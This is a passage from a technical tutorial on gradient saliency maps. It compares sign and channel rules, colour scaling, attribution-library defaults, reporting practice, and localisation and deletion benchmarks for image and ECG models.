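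A more serious problem for SmoothGrad-Squared is that the benchmark gives better scores to maps whose salient pixels lie close together. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared removing scattered random pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same area, using CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 61.95% for the scattered pixels and 5.33% for the rectangle, although neither method used any information about the network. Isolated missing pixels are easier to guess from their neighbours than the contents of a large hole.

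Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps, which can't add information about the network. A Gaussian blur lowered accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby did so in 74. Both also improved most results under ROAD. A better result therefore doesn't by itself show that a map reveals more about the network.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Some of the two methods' advantage probably comes from this clumping, but I doubt that all of it does. With 10% of pixels removed, accuracy was about 10 points lower for Song's rectangle than for random pixels, and 17 points lower for SmoothGrad-Squared than for random pixels on Birdsnap. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the location of the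 removed pixels matters as well as their arrangement.

The benchmark has also been used on data other than photographs. In *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) applied it to a network that uses recordings of brain activity to identify which facial emotion a person is looking at. These recordings differ too much from photographs for the study to count as a replication of the original result.

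### Two methods called SmoothGrad-Squared

Hooker and colleagues and Mayor-Torres and colleagues square each gradient before averaging. Adebayo and colleagues cite the benchmark for SmoothGrad-Squared but define it as the square of SmoothGrad, so they square after averaging. Pixel P gets 1 if the squaring comes first and 0 if it comes afterwards. Squaring afterwards ranks pixels exactly as the absolute value of SmoothGrad does, so the benchmark's results for SmoothGrad-Squared don't apply to Adebayo and colleagues' version. Song and colleagues test both under different names, SG-SQ for squaring first and SG² for squaring afterwards.

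According to Hooker and colleagues, the open-source SmoothGrad code squared each gradient before averaging by default, although the published formula doesn't square at all. A caption should therefore give the formula, because the name "SmoothGrad" could refer to either calculation.

When computing a new map, we can keep both options by storing two running totals for each input value as we process the noisy copies, one of the derivatives and one of their squares. Dividing these totals by n gives SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, and subtracting the square of SmoothGrad from SmoothGrad-Squared gives VarGrad, with no extra backward passes. The square of the mean divided by the mean of the squares measures how consistent each derivative was across the copies. This ratio is 0 for P, 1 for Q and 0.98 for R.

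## Displaying the map and checking what the software did

The earlier steps leave one number per pixel, and a plotting function turns each number into a colour. A badly chosen colour scale can hide real differences or suggest false ones. Some libraries also combine the colour channels at this stage, so the picture may show the result of a different formula from the one the user intended.

### Where zero lands

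A common way to fill the colour range is min–max scaling:

v′ = (v − min) / (max − min)

On a grey scale, the lowest value in the map becomes black and the highest becomes white. This is usually harmless for an absolute map, whose lowest value is close to 0. In a signed map, a pixel with no effect has the value 0, and its shade depends on the map's lowest and highest values. If the values run from −1 to 1, zero is displayed as mid-grey, at 0.5 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). If they run from −0.2 to 1, zero is displayed at 0.2/1.2 = 0.17, which is nearly black and hard to tell from the negative values below it.

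A diverging colour scale has a neutral colour in the middle and a different hue on each side. It solves the problem only if its limits are equally far from zero. With limits of −0.2 and 1, the neutral colour falls at 0.4, so a derivative of +0.3 gets the hue meant for negative values. With limits of −1 and 1, zero gets the neutral colour and −0.2 gets a faint tint of the hue for negative values.

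Equal limits are not always the default. Zennit, a PyTorch attribution library, requires the setting `symmetric=True` for them, according to its guide *Visualizing Results*. The guide compares symmetric and min–max scaling on a pattern of ripples with high crests and shallow troughs. Min–max scaling would put the pattern's zero at about 0.3.

A shifted zero can also spoil a comparison between classes. Smilkov and colleagues scaled the gradients for two classes to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other, and coloured the difference from blue through grey to red. If we did this to signed gradients with the two ranges above, a pixel that affected neither class would get 0.5 − 0.17 = +0.33 and look faintly red. Taking absolute values first would keep zero in place but still lose the difference in strength. Derivatives of 0.5 and 0.05 would cancel if the largest values in their maps were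 1 and 0.1. Subtracting the raw derivatives and scaling the result once is safer.

### Outliers and caps

Smilkov and colleagues also noticed that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest. Suppose one value in an absolute map is 10 and all the others are at most 0.5. Dividing by 10 leaves every other pixel at 5% of full brightness or less, and the map looks almost entirely black. They recommend capping values at the 99th percentile, which lowers every higher value to that level. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then reach full brightness, and the others spread over the whole range.

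The cap makes the strongest pixels indistinguishable. If the 99th percentile is 0.4, the outlier of 10 looks the same as a pixel at 0.4, although it is 25 times as large. It is therefore best to cap only the picture and keep the original values for any ranking or measurement.

A signed map needs the same cap on both sides of zero. SignXAI, another attribution library, finds the 99th percentile of the absolute values, clips the map at plus and minus that level, and divides by it. If fewer than 1% of the pixels are non-zero, the percentile is 0 and can't be used to scale the map, so the library leaves the values unchanged.

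Captum, a widely used PyTorch library from Meta, sets a cap using a setting called `outlier_perc`, which defaults to 2. The code sorts the absolute values and adds them up from the smallest until the sum reaches 98% of the total. The value where it stops becomes the cap. This is different from a cap at the 98th percentile of pixels, which the setting seems to describe. If the absolute values follow an exponential distribution, only about 0.3% of the pixels lie above Captum's cap.

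This cap does not limit an outlier pixel that holds more than 2% of the total, because that pixel sets the scale by itself. To reach that share, its value must be about 16 times the average of the other pixels in a 28 by 28 image of a digit, and about 1,000 times the average in a 224 by 224 photograph.

### Comparing strength between maps

Scaling each map separately gives every image a full range of colours, however weak its gradients are. A map whose values reach 0.9 and one whose values reach 0.009 can look identical. The second may be mostly noise that scaling has made look like a pattern. Captum warns when the number it divides by is below 0.00001, but a map can be far weaker than the others without triggering the warning.

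To compare the strength of several maps, we have to display them all with the same limits, for example the 99th percentile of their pooled absolute values. This requires unscaled values, which some functions don't return by default. *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*, a reference page for the Keras library tf-keras-vis, gives `normalize_map=True` as the default, so the user has to set it to `False`.

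The same problem arises between the positive and negative maps of a single image. The guided-backpropagation code in Olympus divides the positive values by their maximum and the negative values by the magnitude of their minimum. If the derivatives run from −0.2 to 1, both maps reach full brightness, although the strongest negative derivative is only a fifth the size of the strongest positive one. Dividing both maps by the larger magnitude, here 1, would preserve the difference.

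### Overlays

Laying the map over the photograph shows which object each value belongs to, but it mixes the map's brightness with the photograph's. PyHealth, a library for medical models, draws the map at 30% opacity on a scale that runs from black through red and yellow to white. Each displayed colour is then 0.3 times the map colour plus 0.7 times the photograph's colour. As a result, a white pixel with no saliency appears brighter (0.7) than a black pixel with the highest saliency (0.3).

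Captum can also multiply the photograph by the map, which leaves every black pixel black whatever its saliency. Its standard heat map shows zero as white and the highest values as dark blue, so the strongest pixels are the darkest, the reverse of the PyHealth scale. Captum draws a colour bar only if the user asks for one. Placing the map beside the photograph, with a colour bar, avoids these misreadings.

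### What the libraries do by default

The table lists the defaults of six functions, in the order each function applies them. The reasons for preferring one sign treatment or channel rule over another do not depend on the library.

| Function | Sign | Channels | Scaling | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, `Saliency` | Absolute | Keeps all three | None | Source code, March 2026 |
| Captum, `visualize_image_attr` | Absolute, but only after adding the channels | Adds the values it receives | Cap based on 2% of the total | Source code, June 2026 |
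| Xplique, `Saliency` | Absolute | Max rule | None described | Documentation, undated |
| PyHealth, `BasicGradientSaliencyMaps` | Absolute | Max rule | None, though its plots run from the lowest value to the highest | Source code, June 2026 |
| MONAI, `VanillaGrad` | Signed | Keeps all three | None | Development source code, July 2026 |
| PAIR, `VisualizeImageGrayscale` | Absolute | Combines the absolute values, probably by adding them | Cap at a percentile the user chooses | README, undated |

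MONAI is a toolkit for medical imaging, and PAIR is the Google research group behind the `saliency` library. The max rule also appears to be the default in release 1.8 of the explanation toolbox for MindSpore, Huawei's deep-learning framework, judging by the name of its aggregation function, `abs_max`.

The two Captum functions need particular care because people use them together. `Saliency` returns three values per pixel, and `visualize_image_attr` adds them before it deals with the sign. The result therefore depends on whether the signs were still there when the plotting function received the gradient. For the pixels A (0.6, −0.6, 0), B (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and C (−0.9, 0, 0), the possible values before scaling are:

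| Setting in `Saliency` | Setting in the plotting function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `abs=True` (default) | `absolute_value` (default) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| `abs=True` | `all` | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| `abs=False` | `absolute_value` | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| `abs=False` | `all` | 0 | +1.5 | −0.9 |
| `abs=False` | `positive` | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

With both defaults, the picture follows the sum rule, although Captum's documentation cites the paper by Simonyan and colleagues, which used the max rule. The second row may be the most misleading. If someone asks the plotting function for both signs but forgets that `Saliency` has already removed the signs, the map is entirely green, the colour for positive values, and they may conclude that no derivative is negative. In the third row, pixel A disappears because its derivatives cancel before the plotting function takes the absolute value.

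The plotting function also accepts an array with one value per pixel, in which case it skips the addition. The simplest way to control the result is therefore to apply the chosen channel rule before plotting.

Other defaults are easy to overlook because they concern the output or change with the method:

- The formula in the documentation of PyHealth contains the derivative of the predicted class's score, but the code differentiates a value called `y_prob`, the predicted probability. The resulting map can rank pixels differently from a score map.
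- Xplique differentiates the network's last layer unless told otherwise, and its documentation recommends the layer before the softmax. A user who keeps the default with a network that ends in a softmax gets the gradient of the probability.
- The channel rule can differ between methods within one library. According to Xplique's *Gradient Input*, the default for gradient × input is the mean over the channels, whereas plain saliency uses the maximum. For pixel A's earlier contributions of +0.48, −0.42 and 0, this gives +0.02 instead of +0.06. The ranking is the same as with the sum, but the values no longer add up to a change in the score.
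- `SmoothGrad` in MONAI squares each gradient before averaging unless the user sets `magnitude=False`. It adds up the squares, takes the square root and only then divides by the number of noisy copies, n. The result is the root mean square divided by √n. A derivative that is 0.3 in every copy gets 0.06 with the default 25 copies and 0.03 with 100. The order of the values doesn't change, but maps made with different numbers of copies are on different scales.

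### One name in three recent papers

Research papers are no more consistent than the software, and a single paper may use more than one formula. *AGOP as Explanation*, from May 2026, first describes "VanillaGrad" as the absolute gradient, with no channel rule, then uses the sum rule. It uses absolute values rather than squares "to match standard saliency implementations", but the table of defaults shows that implementations have no standard rule for channels.

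The paper also argues that absolute values and squares put the pixels in the same order, so tests that use only the ranking would give identical results. This is true of its grey-scale images but not of the colour images in its other benchmark. Adding the squared derivatives gives the same ranking as the L2 rule, which puts C first among the three example pixels, while the sum rule puts it last.

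*Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (April 2025) keeps the sign when looking for compact positive regions, but measures their strength with the L1 norm, which ignores it. On average, the values inside these regions were 109 times as large as those outside in one dataset and 356 times as large in the other. Dividing a whole map by a constant would not change such ratios, but capping its values or shifting its zero would.

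In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey accept both the signed and the absolute form as "saliency", so readers need the formula or the code to tell which one a paper used.

### A test with a linear model

Documentation can be out of date, and code can behave differently once several functions run in sequence. A linear model with known weights provides a quick check of the software, because its input gradient equals the weights for every image.

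Take an image that is one pixel high and four pixels wide, and a network with a single linear layer. Give the first three pixels the derivatives of A, B and C as their weights for class 1. Give the fourth, D, three zeros. PyTorch stores all the red values first, then the green and then the blue, so the twelve weights in order are:

- red: 0.6, 0.5, −0.9, 0
- green: −0.6, 0.5, 0, 0
- blue: 0, 0.5, 0, 0

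You can check the function by running it for class 1 and comparing the result with this table. The last column applies if the function divides the map by its largest absolute value.

| Calculation | A, B, C | A, B, C after division |
|---|---|---|
| Max rule | 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.67, 0.56, 1 |
| Sum rule | 1.2, 1.5, 0.9 | 0.8, 1, 0.6 |
| Mean of the absolute derivatives | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.8, 1, 0.6 |
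| L2 rule | 0.849, 0.866, 0.9 | 0.94, 0.96, 1 |
| Signed sum | 0, 1.5, −0.9 | 0, 1, −0.6 |
| Signed sum, then absolute value | 0, 1.5, 0.9 | 0, 1, 0.6 |
| Largest derivative, without the absolute value | 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.83, 0 |

If the function returns three values per pixel, it hasn't applied a channel rule yet, and the test should include whatever plotting function comes next. Pixel D shows what value zero takes after scaling. Min–max scaling of the signed sum, for example, maps D to 0.9/2.4 = 0.375. If the values are about 4.4 times as large as expected, the code probably normalises the image internally with the usual ImageNet constants.

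Adding a second class shows whether the function differentiates the score or the probability. If class 2 has the same weights as class 1 at pixel B and zeros everywhere else, the score map for class 1 stays the same. In a map of the probability, B drops to 0, because changing B moves both scores equally. Some functions, including the one in PyHealth, always compute the map for the class with the highest output. Adding a large enough constant to the class 1 score makes these functions choose class 1 without changing the derivatives of the scores.

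Running the test on a black image and then on a white one shows whether the function multiplies the gradient by the input. A score gradient gives the same map both times, while gradient × input with a black baseline gives zeros for the black image.

The linear model can't show whether SmoothGrad code removes the signs before or after averaging, because the derivatives are the same in every noisy copy. The V-shaped score used earlier, |x − 0.5|, can show this at x = 0.5. Over repeated runs, the results scatter around 0 if the code averages first, and are the same positive number each time if it squares or takes absolute values first. MONAI sets the noise level from the range of values in the image, so it adds no noise unless the test image has at least one other pixel with a different value.

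### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution methods, which they say is not an established standard. For the second item, authors state whether the values are signed, absolute, normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured. This covers most of the choices behind a gradient map, but it is easy to answer too briefly. In Sarpong and Commey's own example for an image classifier, the whole entry is "pixel-level attribution", which gives neither the sign nor the channel rule.

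For a gradient map, a methods section should state:

1. The output that was differentiated (score, probability or loss) and the class, including whether it is the predicted or the labelled one. This is part of the checklist's first item.
2. The units of the input, meaning raw or normalised values. The checklist doesn't ask for these.
3. The treatment of the sign and the channel rule, written as one formula so that the order is clear.
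4. For averaged maps, the number of copies, the noise level, the random seed, and whether the signs were removed before or after averaging. The seventh item asks for the number of samples and the seeds.
5. The baseline, if the method multiplies the gradient by the input. This is the third item.
6. The cap, the colour scale and its limits, and whether all the images share those limits.
7. The library, its version, the functions used and every setting changed from its default. The checklist doesn't ask for the software version.

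The last three checklist items are sanity checks, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes such as saturation. Most of these require experiments as well as a description of the method.

A description of a map made with the Captum defaults could read: "We differentiated the pre-softmax score of the predicted class with respect to the normalised input and summed the absolute derivatives over the three channels. We scaled each map separately, with Captum's default 2% cap, and coloured it from white (zero) to dark blue." Adding the Captum version number would complete the description.

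## What localisation and deletion tests show

Researchers have mostly tested saliency maps with deletion tests and with localisation tests, which compare the map with the outline of an object that should matter. Most studies compare whole methods, such as SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and keep the treatment of the sign and the colour channels fixed. In the few that vary this treatment, magnitudes have tended to do better at localisation, and positive derivatives at deletion with black pixels.

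### Scenes in which the relevant object is known

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. Every scene comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", which a network can answer from one object. The software that draws the scene also records which pixels belong to that object, providing an exact mask to compare the saliency map with. The dataset has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions about several.

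The network under test, a Relation Network, combines a small convolutional network for the image with a language component for the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues differentiated the score of the predicted answer and scored the maps with two measures:

- Mass accuracy is the sum of the map's values inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole image.
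- Rank accuracy takes the K highest-ranked pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the mask, and gives the share of them that lie inside it.

If the mask has 400 pixels and 100 of the 400 highest-ranked pixels fall inside it, the rank accuracy is 0.25. On either measure, a map of random values would score about the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

Both measures need one non-negative value per pixel. If R_i is the value that a method gives to channel i, three of the ten channel rules matter for the results:

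- max-norm: max |R_i|, which is the max rule
- l2-norm-sq: Σ R_i², which is the square of the L2 rule
- pos,l2-norm-sq: Σ max(R_i, 0)², which ignores negative values

For the gradient method, R_i was either the derivative or its square. Arras and colleagues reported only the best combination for each measure, so scores for the plain and squared gradients aren't available under every rule. The method's best mass accuracy, 0.49, came from the squared gradient with l2-norm-sq, and its best rank accuracy, 0.34, came from the plain gradient with the max rule.

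The max rule gave the best rank accuracy for every method that had channels to combine. This is the most direct experimental support for the rule, which Simonyan and colleagues chose without explanation. None of the four rules that ignored negative values gave the best rank accuracy, so the result also supports using the magnitude for localisation. With nearly 40,000 questions, the order is unlikely to be due to chance, but the margins may be small. The colours of the scenes may have helped the max rule, because it favours pixels where one channel dominates, and most objects are coloured while the background is grey.

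Comparing the plain gradient with the squared gradient is less informative. Squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels under the max rule, because the channel with the largest absolute derivative also has the largest square. The two versions should therefore have the same rank accuracy, apart from rounding.

The combination that scores highest on mass accuracy squares each derivative twice, once in the method and again in the channel rule before adding, so each pixel's value is the sum of three fourth powers. For pixels A (0.6, −0.6, 0), B (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and C (−0.9, 0, 0), the sums are 0.26, 0.19 and 0.66. The max rule ranks the pixels in the same order. In general, the higher the power, the more the derivative with the largest absolute value dominates the sum.

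Raising the absolute derivatives to a high power can also increase mass accuracy without changing the pixel ranking. Suppose a grey-scale image has two object pixels with absolute derivatives of 0.9 and eight background pixels with 0.3.

| Value of each pixel | Total on the object | Total on the background | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute derivative | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.43 | 1 |
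| Second power | 1.62 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Fourth power | 1.31 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 1 |

If the largest derivative were on the background, the fourth power would lower the score instead. The measure then depends on a few extreme pixels, which may be why the gradient's mass accuracy varied so much between questions (standard deviation 0.35). Rank accuracy is the better guide to whether a sign treatment or channel rule finds the object.

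The scores of the gradient also depend on the mask:

| Questions and mask | Share of the image in the mask | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, the object in question | 2.6% on average | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Simple, the same, masks over 1,000 pixels | over 6% | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Simple, all objects in the scene | 16% on average | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Complex, the objects singled out by the question | 5% on average | 0.45 | 0.28 |

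On the simple questions, the rank accuracy for the object being asked about is about 13 times what a random map would get. The result for all objects is weaker, since 64% of the highest-ranked pixels lie on the grey background when K is large enough to cover every object in the scene. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the score back through the network, does much better on the simple questions, with a mass accuracy of 0.85 and a rank accuracy of 0.72 for the object being asked about.

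SmoothGrad reached 0.60 and 0.49 on the same questions, but only with 300 noisy copies and a noise level of 5%. With at most 100 copies and at least 10% noise, its mass accuracy fell by at least 0.10 and its rank accuracy by at least 0.08. At these settings, which are close to the usual ones, it was not much better than a single gradient. For rank accuracy, averaging the signed derivatives and then applying the max rule beat averaging the squares, which is the opposite of the remove-and-retrain result.

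Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. It scored 0.71 and 0.53 on the two measures with a grey baseline made from the average colour of the training images, but only 0.27 on both with a black one. For a method that multiplies by the distance from a baseline, the choice of baseline can matter more than the channel rule.

*AGOP as Explanation* uses the scenes for a different task. A ResNet-18 classified each scene by whether most of its objects were metal or rubber, and the mask covered all the objects, about 16.2% of the pixels. With the sum rule, 16.2% of the gradient map's total fell on the objects, compared with 15.4% for a random map. The highest value was on an object in 28.2% of images, compared with 15.8% for a random map. The sum rule probably explains some of the gap between these results and the original benchmark's, because it adds plain absolute values instead of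 fourth powers. But the network and task also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the rule alone.

### Positive, negative and absolute variants

Huang and Liu directly compared treatments of the sign in their work on Guided AbsoluteGrad, a method that averages the absolute gradients of noisy copies of the input and then weakens the pixels whose gradients vary little between the copies. They made a positive, a negative and an absolute version of each of five existing methods: SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Guided IG and BlurIG (both relatives of integrated gradients), and guided backpropagation. They then divided each version's score by the original method's score and averaged the ratios over the five methods.

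They used three sets of images, all with a confidence above 90% in the correct class:

- 3,976 photographs from ImageNet-S, which includes object outlines, with a ResNet-50
- 3,000 images of skin lesions from the ISIC challenges, with an EfficientNet
- 5,432 photographs of places from Places365, with a DenseNet-161

Their main measure, which they designed themselves, is called ReCover And Predict (RCAP). It starts from a blank image, such as a black one, and restores the top 10% of the pixels, then the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. At each step it multiplies the probability of the correct class by the share of the map's total that the restored pixels hold. RCAP is the average of the five products. They also reported a deletion score (lower is better) and an insertion score (higher is better), which adds the highest-ranked pixels first.

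| Measure | Images | Positive | Negative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCAP (higher is better) | ImageNet-S | 1.71 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| | ISIC | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | Places365 | 2.26 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | ImageNet-S | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| | ISIC | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| | Places365 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet-S | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
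| | ISIC | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| | Places365 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.12 |

Compared with the original method, taking absolute values doubled RCAP on ImageNet-S, raised it by 64% on Places365 and made almost no difference on the skin lesion dataset. It changed deletion scores by at most 5%, and positive maps had the best deletion score on all three datasets. Absolute maps had slightly better insertion scores.

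The RCAP gains look suspicious because negative maps also produce them. On Places365, removing all the positive values improved RCAP by 73%, although it worsened both deletion and insertion scores. The scaling may be responsible. RCAP requires values between 0 and 1, and min–max scaling of a signed map moves zero to somewhere in the middle of that range, so every pixel with no effect adds to the total.

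Suppose a map has ten pixels, with values of +1, −1 and eight zeros. Min–max scaling changes these to 1, 0 and eight values of 0.5, which add up to 5, so the top pixel holds 20% of the total. In the positive map, the same pixel holds 100%. The restored image and its probability are identical for both maps, but the first product in RCAP is five times as large for the positive map. If Huang and Liu scaled their signed maps in this way, much of the improvement comes from the scaling, which turns zeros into positive values.

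Another experiment by Huang and Liu shows how strongly RCAP depends on the spread of the values. When they strengthened the filter in their method from no filtering to the 85th percentile, RCAP on ImageNet-S rose by 42%, but deletion only changed from 0.1075 to 0.1042 and insertion from 0.6843 to 0.6815. They consider this sensitivity an advantage, since a map with less scattered saliency is easier to read. Readability is a reasonable goal, but it is different from showing what the network responds to.

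The object outlines in ImageNet-S provide better evidence for using the magnitude. A loss that measures the mismatch between map and outline fell by 9% with absolute values and rose by 1% with either positive or negative maps. All three versions move zero to the bottom of the scale, so that change can't explain the difference. The effect is modest, and a second measure, the mean absolute error, hardly changed. Still, the result is consistent with CLEVR-XAI, where magnitudes also covered objects better than positive values alone.

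The five methods do not include the plain gradient, which Huang and Liu tested only in its original form. On the skin lesions, though, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation have identical scores to four decimal places on all three measures. EfficientNet normally uses a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, so guided backpropagation probably had nothing to modify. One of the five methods in the ISIC average would then be equivalent to the plain gradient, but the average doesn't show how removing the sign affected that method.

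### Painting pixels black or white

The deletion tests in *A matter of attitude* use plain gradients. Llorente and colleagues compared the usual absolute map with their positive and negative maps, all under the max rule, on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet). They trained a basic convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on each dataset, and also used a ResNet-18 and a ConvNeXt already trained on other images.

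One deletion test painted pixels black in order of their rank, mostly in steps of 10%, and recorded how far the predictions still agreed with the original ones, a measure called allegiance. The area under the allegiance curve is small if the predictions change early. The test was then repeated with white pixels and the negative map.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Absolute, black | Positive, black | Absolute, white | Negative, white |
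|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, basic network | 63% | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 76% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Imagenette, basic network | 62% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Imagenette, pretrained ResNet-18 | 97% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Imagenette, pretrained ConvNeXt | 99% | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

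Either the positive or the negative map did best in each of the twelve comparisons. The gap was largest for the networks trained from scratch, where the positive map cut the area by 39% to 52%. For the two pretrained networks, the reduction was about 25%.

The active map, which keeps a positive derivative only if no other class has a larger one, was never better than the simple positive map on the black test. This may be partly because it has many zeros. Llorente and colleagues stopped removing pixels when no non-zero ones were left, and the curve is flat from that point on. This happened after about 50% of the image for the active and inactive maps and about 80% for the positive and negative ones. The absolute map has few zeros, so its curve can keep falling, which puts the maps that performed better at a disadvantage.

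More importantly, the test favours maps that keep the sign. If a pixel has value x and derivative g, painting it black changes the score by about −g × x, and painting it white changes it by about g × (1 − x). To first order, blackening a pixel with a positive derivative therefore lowers the score. The absolute map also selects pixels with negative derivatives, and blackening those raises the score.

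Suppose four grey-scale pixels all have the value 0.5, and their derivatives are +0.9 (K), −0.8 (L), +0.6 (M) and −0.5 (N). Changing the top two pixels of each map has these first-order effects on the score:

| Map | Top two pixels | Both black | Both white | Each moved by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | K and L | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Positive | K and M | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.15 |
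| Negative | L and N | +0.65 | −0.65 | −0.13 |

The absolute map contains the two pixels to which the score is most sensitive, but blackening them barely changes the score because their effects cancel. Because of how the maps are defined, the positive map does best when the deleted pixels are set to black, the negative map does best when they are set to white, and the absolute map does best when we can choose the direction of change for each pixel.

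Llorente and colleagues argue that any replacement value introduces an unknown bias unless we separate the pixels that should be brighter from those that should be darker. Separating them makes the result easier to interpret, since we know what blackening should do to each group, but it doesn't make the comparison with the absolute map fair.

The experiment does show that the sign has some predictive value even for large changes. Changing a pixel from its present value to black is a large step, and the local derivative could easily have had the wrong sign. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of large changes in Inception V3. Here the signs were useful in all six networks, including two accurate pretrained ones. This supports using the positive and negative maps to decide which pixels to darken or brighten, but it doesn't show that the maps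 find pixels that matter more.

Blackening a pixel sets red, green and blue to 0 together, but the max rule ranks the pixel by only one channel. Pixel A has a value of 0.6 in the positive map, but with the colour given earlier, its channels' contributions nearly cancel, and blackening it lowers the score by only 0.06. To first order, the best ranking for the black test is gradient × input with a black baseline, summed over the channels with their signs kept. Huang and Liu's results are consistent with this: integrated gradients, which also measures contributions, had a better deletion score on ImageNet-S than the plain gradient (0.086 against 0.129).

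### What a neutral replacement would look like

A replacement favours neither sign of the gradient if it is equally likely to raise or lower a pixel by the same amount. For example, a pixel at 0.3 might become 0.1 or 0.5. To first order, the average change in the score is then 0, whichever map is used to choose the pixels. If the prediction still gets worse on average, the cause must be something other than the direction of the change, such as the loss of detail that the network needs. Pixels close to black or white need smaller steps to stay within the valid range.

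Common replacements are only roughly neutral. Painting a pixel with the average colour of the dataset brightens dark pixels and darkens bright ones, so a positive derivative isn't enough to predict whether the score will fall. The bias may average out over many images if the sign of a derivative is unrelated to the brightness of its pixel. The same applies to random colours, which average to mid-grey.

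It is harder to design a deletion test that favours no channel rule. If we move each channel up or down at random by a fixed step and measure the typical size of the change in the score, the L2 rule ranks pixels best to first order, because the squares of independent effects add up. Other kinds of edit favour the sum rule or the max rule, as explained earlier. A deletion test can therefore show which channel rule best predicts the effect of a particular kind of edit, but not which rule is best in general.

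A simple control would be to test every map twice, once replacing the top pixels with black and once with white. If whitening the top pixels of the positive map preserves the predictions better than whitening those of the absolute map, then the direction of the pixel change explains much of the positive map's success with black. Llorente and colleagues expected whitening to have the opposite effect to blackening, but their tables include only the pairings that should harm the prediction.

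Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied three deletion-type measures on a CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy. One removed the most relevant pixels first and another the least relevant, replacing them with either the dataset mean or a random colour. The third changed one pixel at a time and correlated the effect with the pixel's value in the map. The study found that such details of the test could significantly affect the result, that the ranking of methods could be unreliable from one image to the next, and that the measures did not capture the same property.

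In Huang and Liu's tests, Grad-CAM showed this disagreement on all three sets of images, with the worst deletion score and the best insertion score of all the methods. Its maps consist of large smooth patches, and adding such a patch to a blank image probably gives the network a recognisable piece of the object. Deleting the scattered pixels that a gradient map highlights covers the object with speckle, which may confuse the network sooner than one clean hole would.

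### Heart recordings with several channels

A study of electrocardiograms shows that the best treatment of the sign can depend on how the channels were processed beforehand. Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, trained networks to separate normal from abnormal heartbeats. One network received the standard 12-lead recording, which has twelve channels, and was 83% accurate. Another received CineECG, a 3D reconstruction of the electrical impulse's path through the heart, and was 79% accurate.

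Two experts marked the important parts of 20 recordings, and the researchers compared the marks with three sets of contribution values: the 12-lead network's, the CineECG network's, and the 12-lead values mapped onto the CineECG path. The values came mostly from integrated gradients, and positive ones support the diagnosis. To map the 12-lead values, the researchers added the twelve leads' values at each moment, keeping their signs.

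The test compared three treatments of the gradient's sign. The absolute version ignored the sign, the positive version set negative values to 0, and the third version scaled the signed values from lowest to highest, which keeps their order. Each cell gives the overlap with the marked parts (the shared area divided by the combined area), then the rank correlation between the values and the marks.

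| Source of the values | Absolute | Positive | Signed, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-lead network | 0.32, 0.18 | 0.28, 0.08 | 0.28, 0.04 |
| CineECG network | 0.33, 0.03 | 0.32, 0.01 | 0.34, 0.01 |
| 12-lead values, mapped | 0.36, −0.07 | 0.37, 0.17 | 0.40, 0.22 |

Absolute values worked best for the separate leads and worst for the mapped version, where the rank correlation fell to −0.07. The mapped result makes sense if the total of the twelve leads is the net evidence for the diagnosis, because its absolute value ranks strong evidence against the diagnosis as high as strong evidence for it. It is less clear why absolute values suited the separate leads. Contributions may change sign several times within one wave, in which case the absolute value would mark the whole wave, while the positive part would mark only pieces of it.

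These results are tentative because they come from 20 recordings. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.07 runs from −0.18 to 0.08, so the true correlation may well be zero. The signed version's interval, 0.11 to 0.29, lies entirely above that range, but the two versions' intervals for area overlap share some values. Dobiczek and colleagues also chose the thresholds and explanation methods that gave the best agreement on the same 20 recordings. The study is a good reason to test the sign again after combining channels, but it provides little evidence about gradient maps of photographs.

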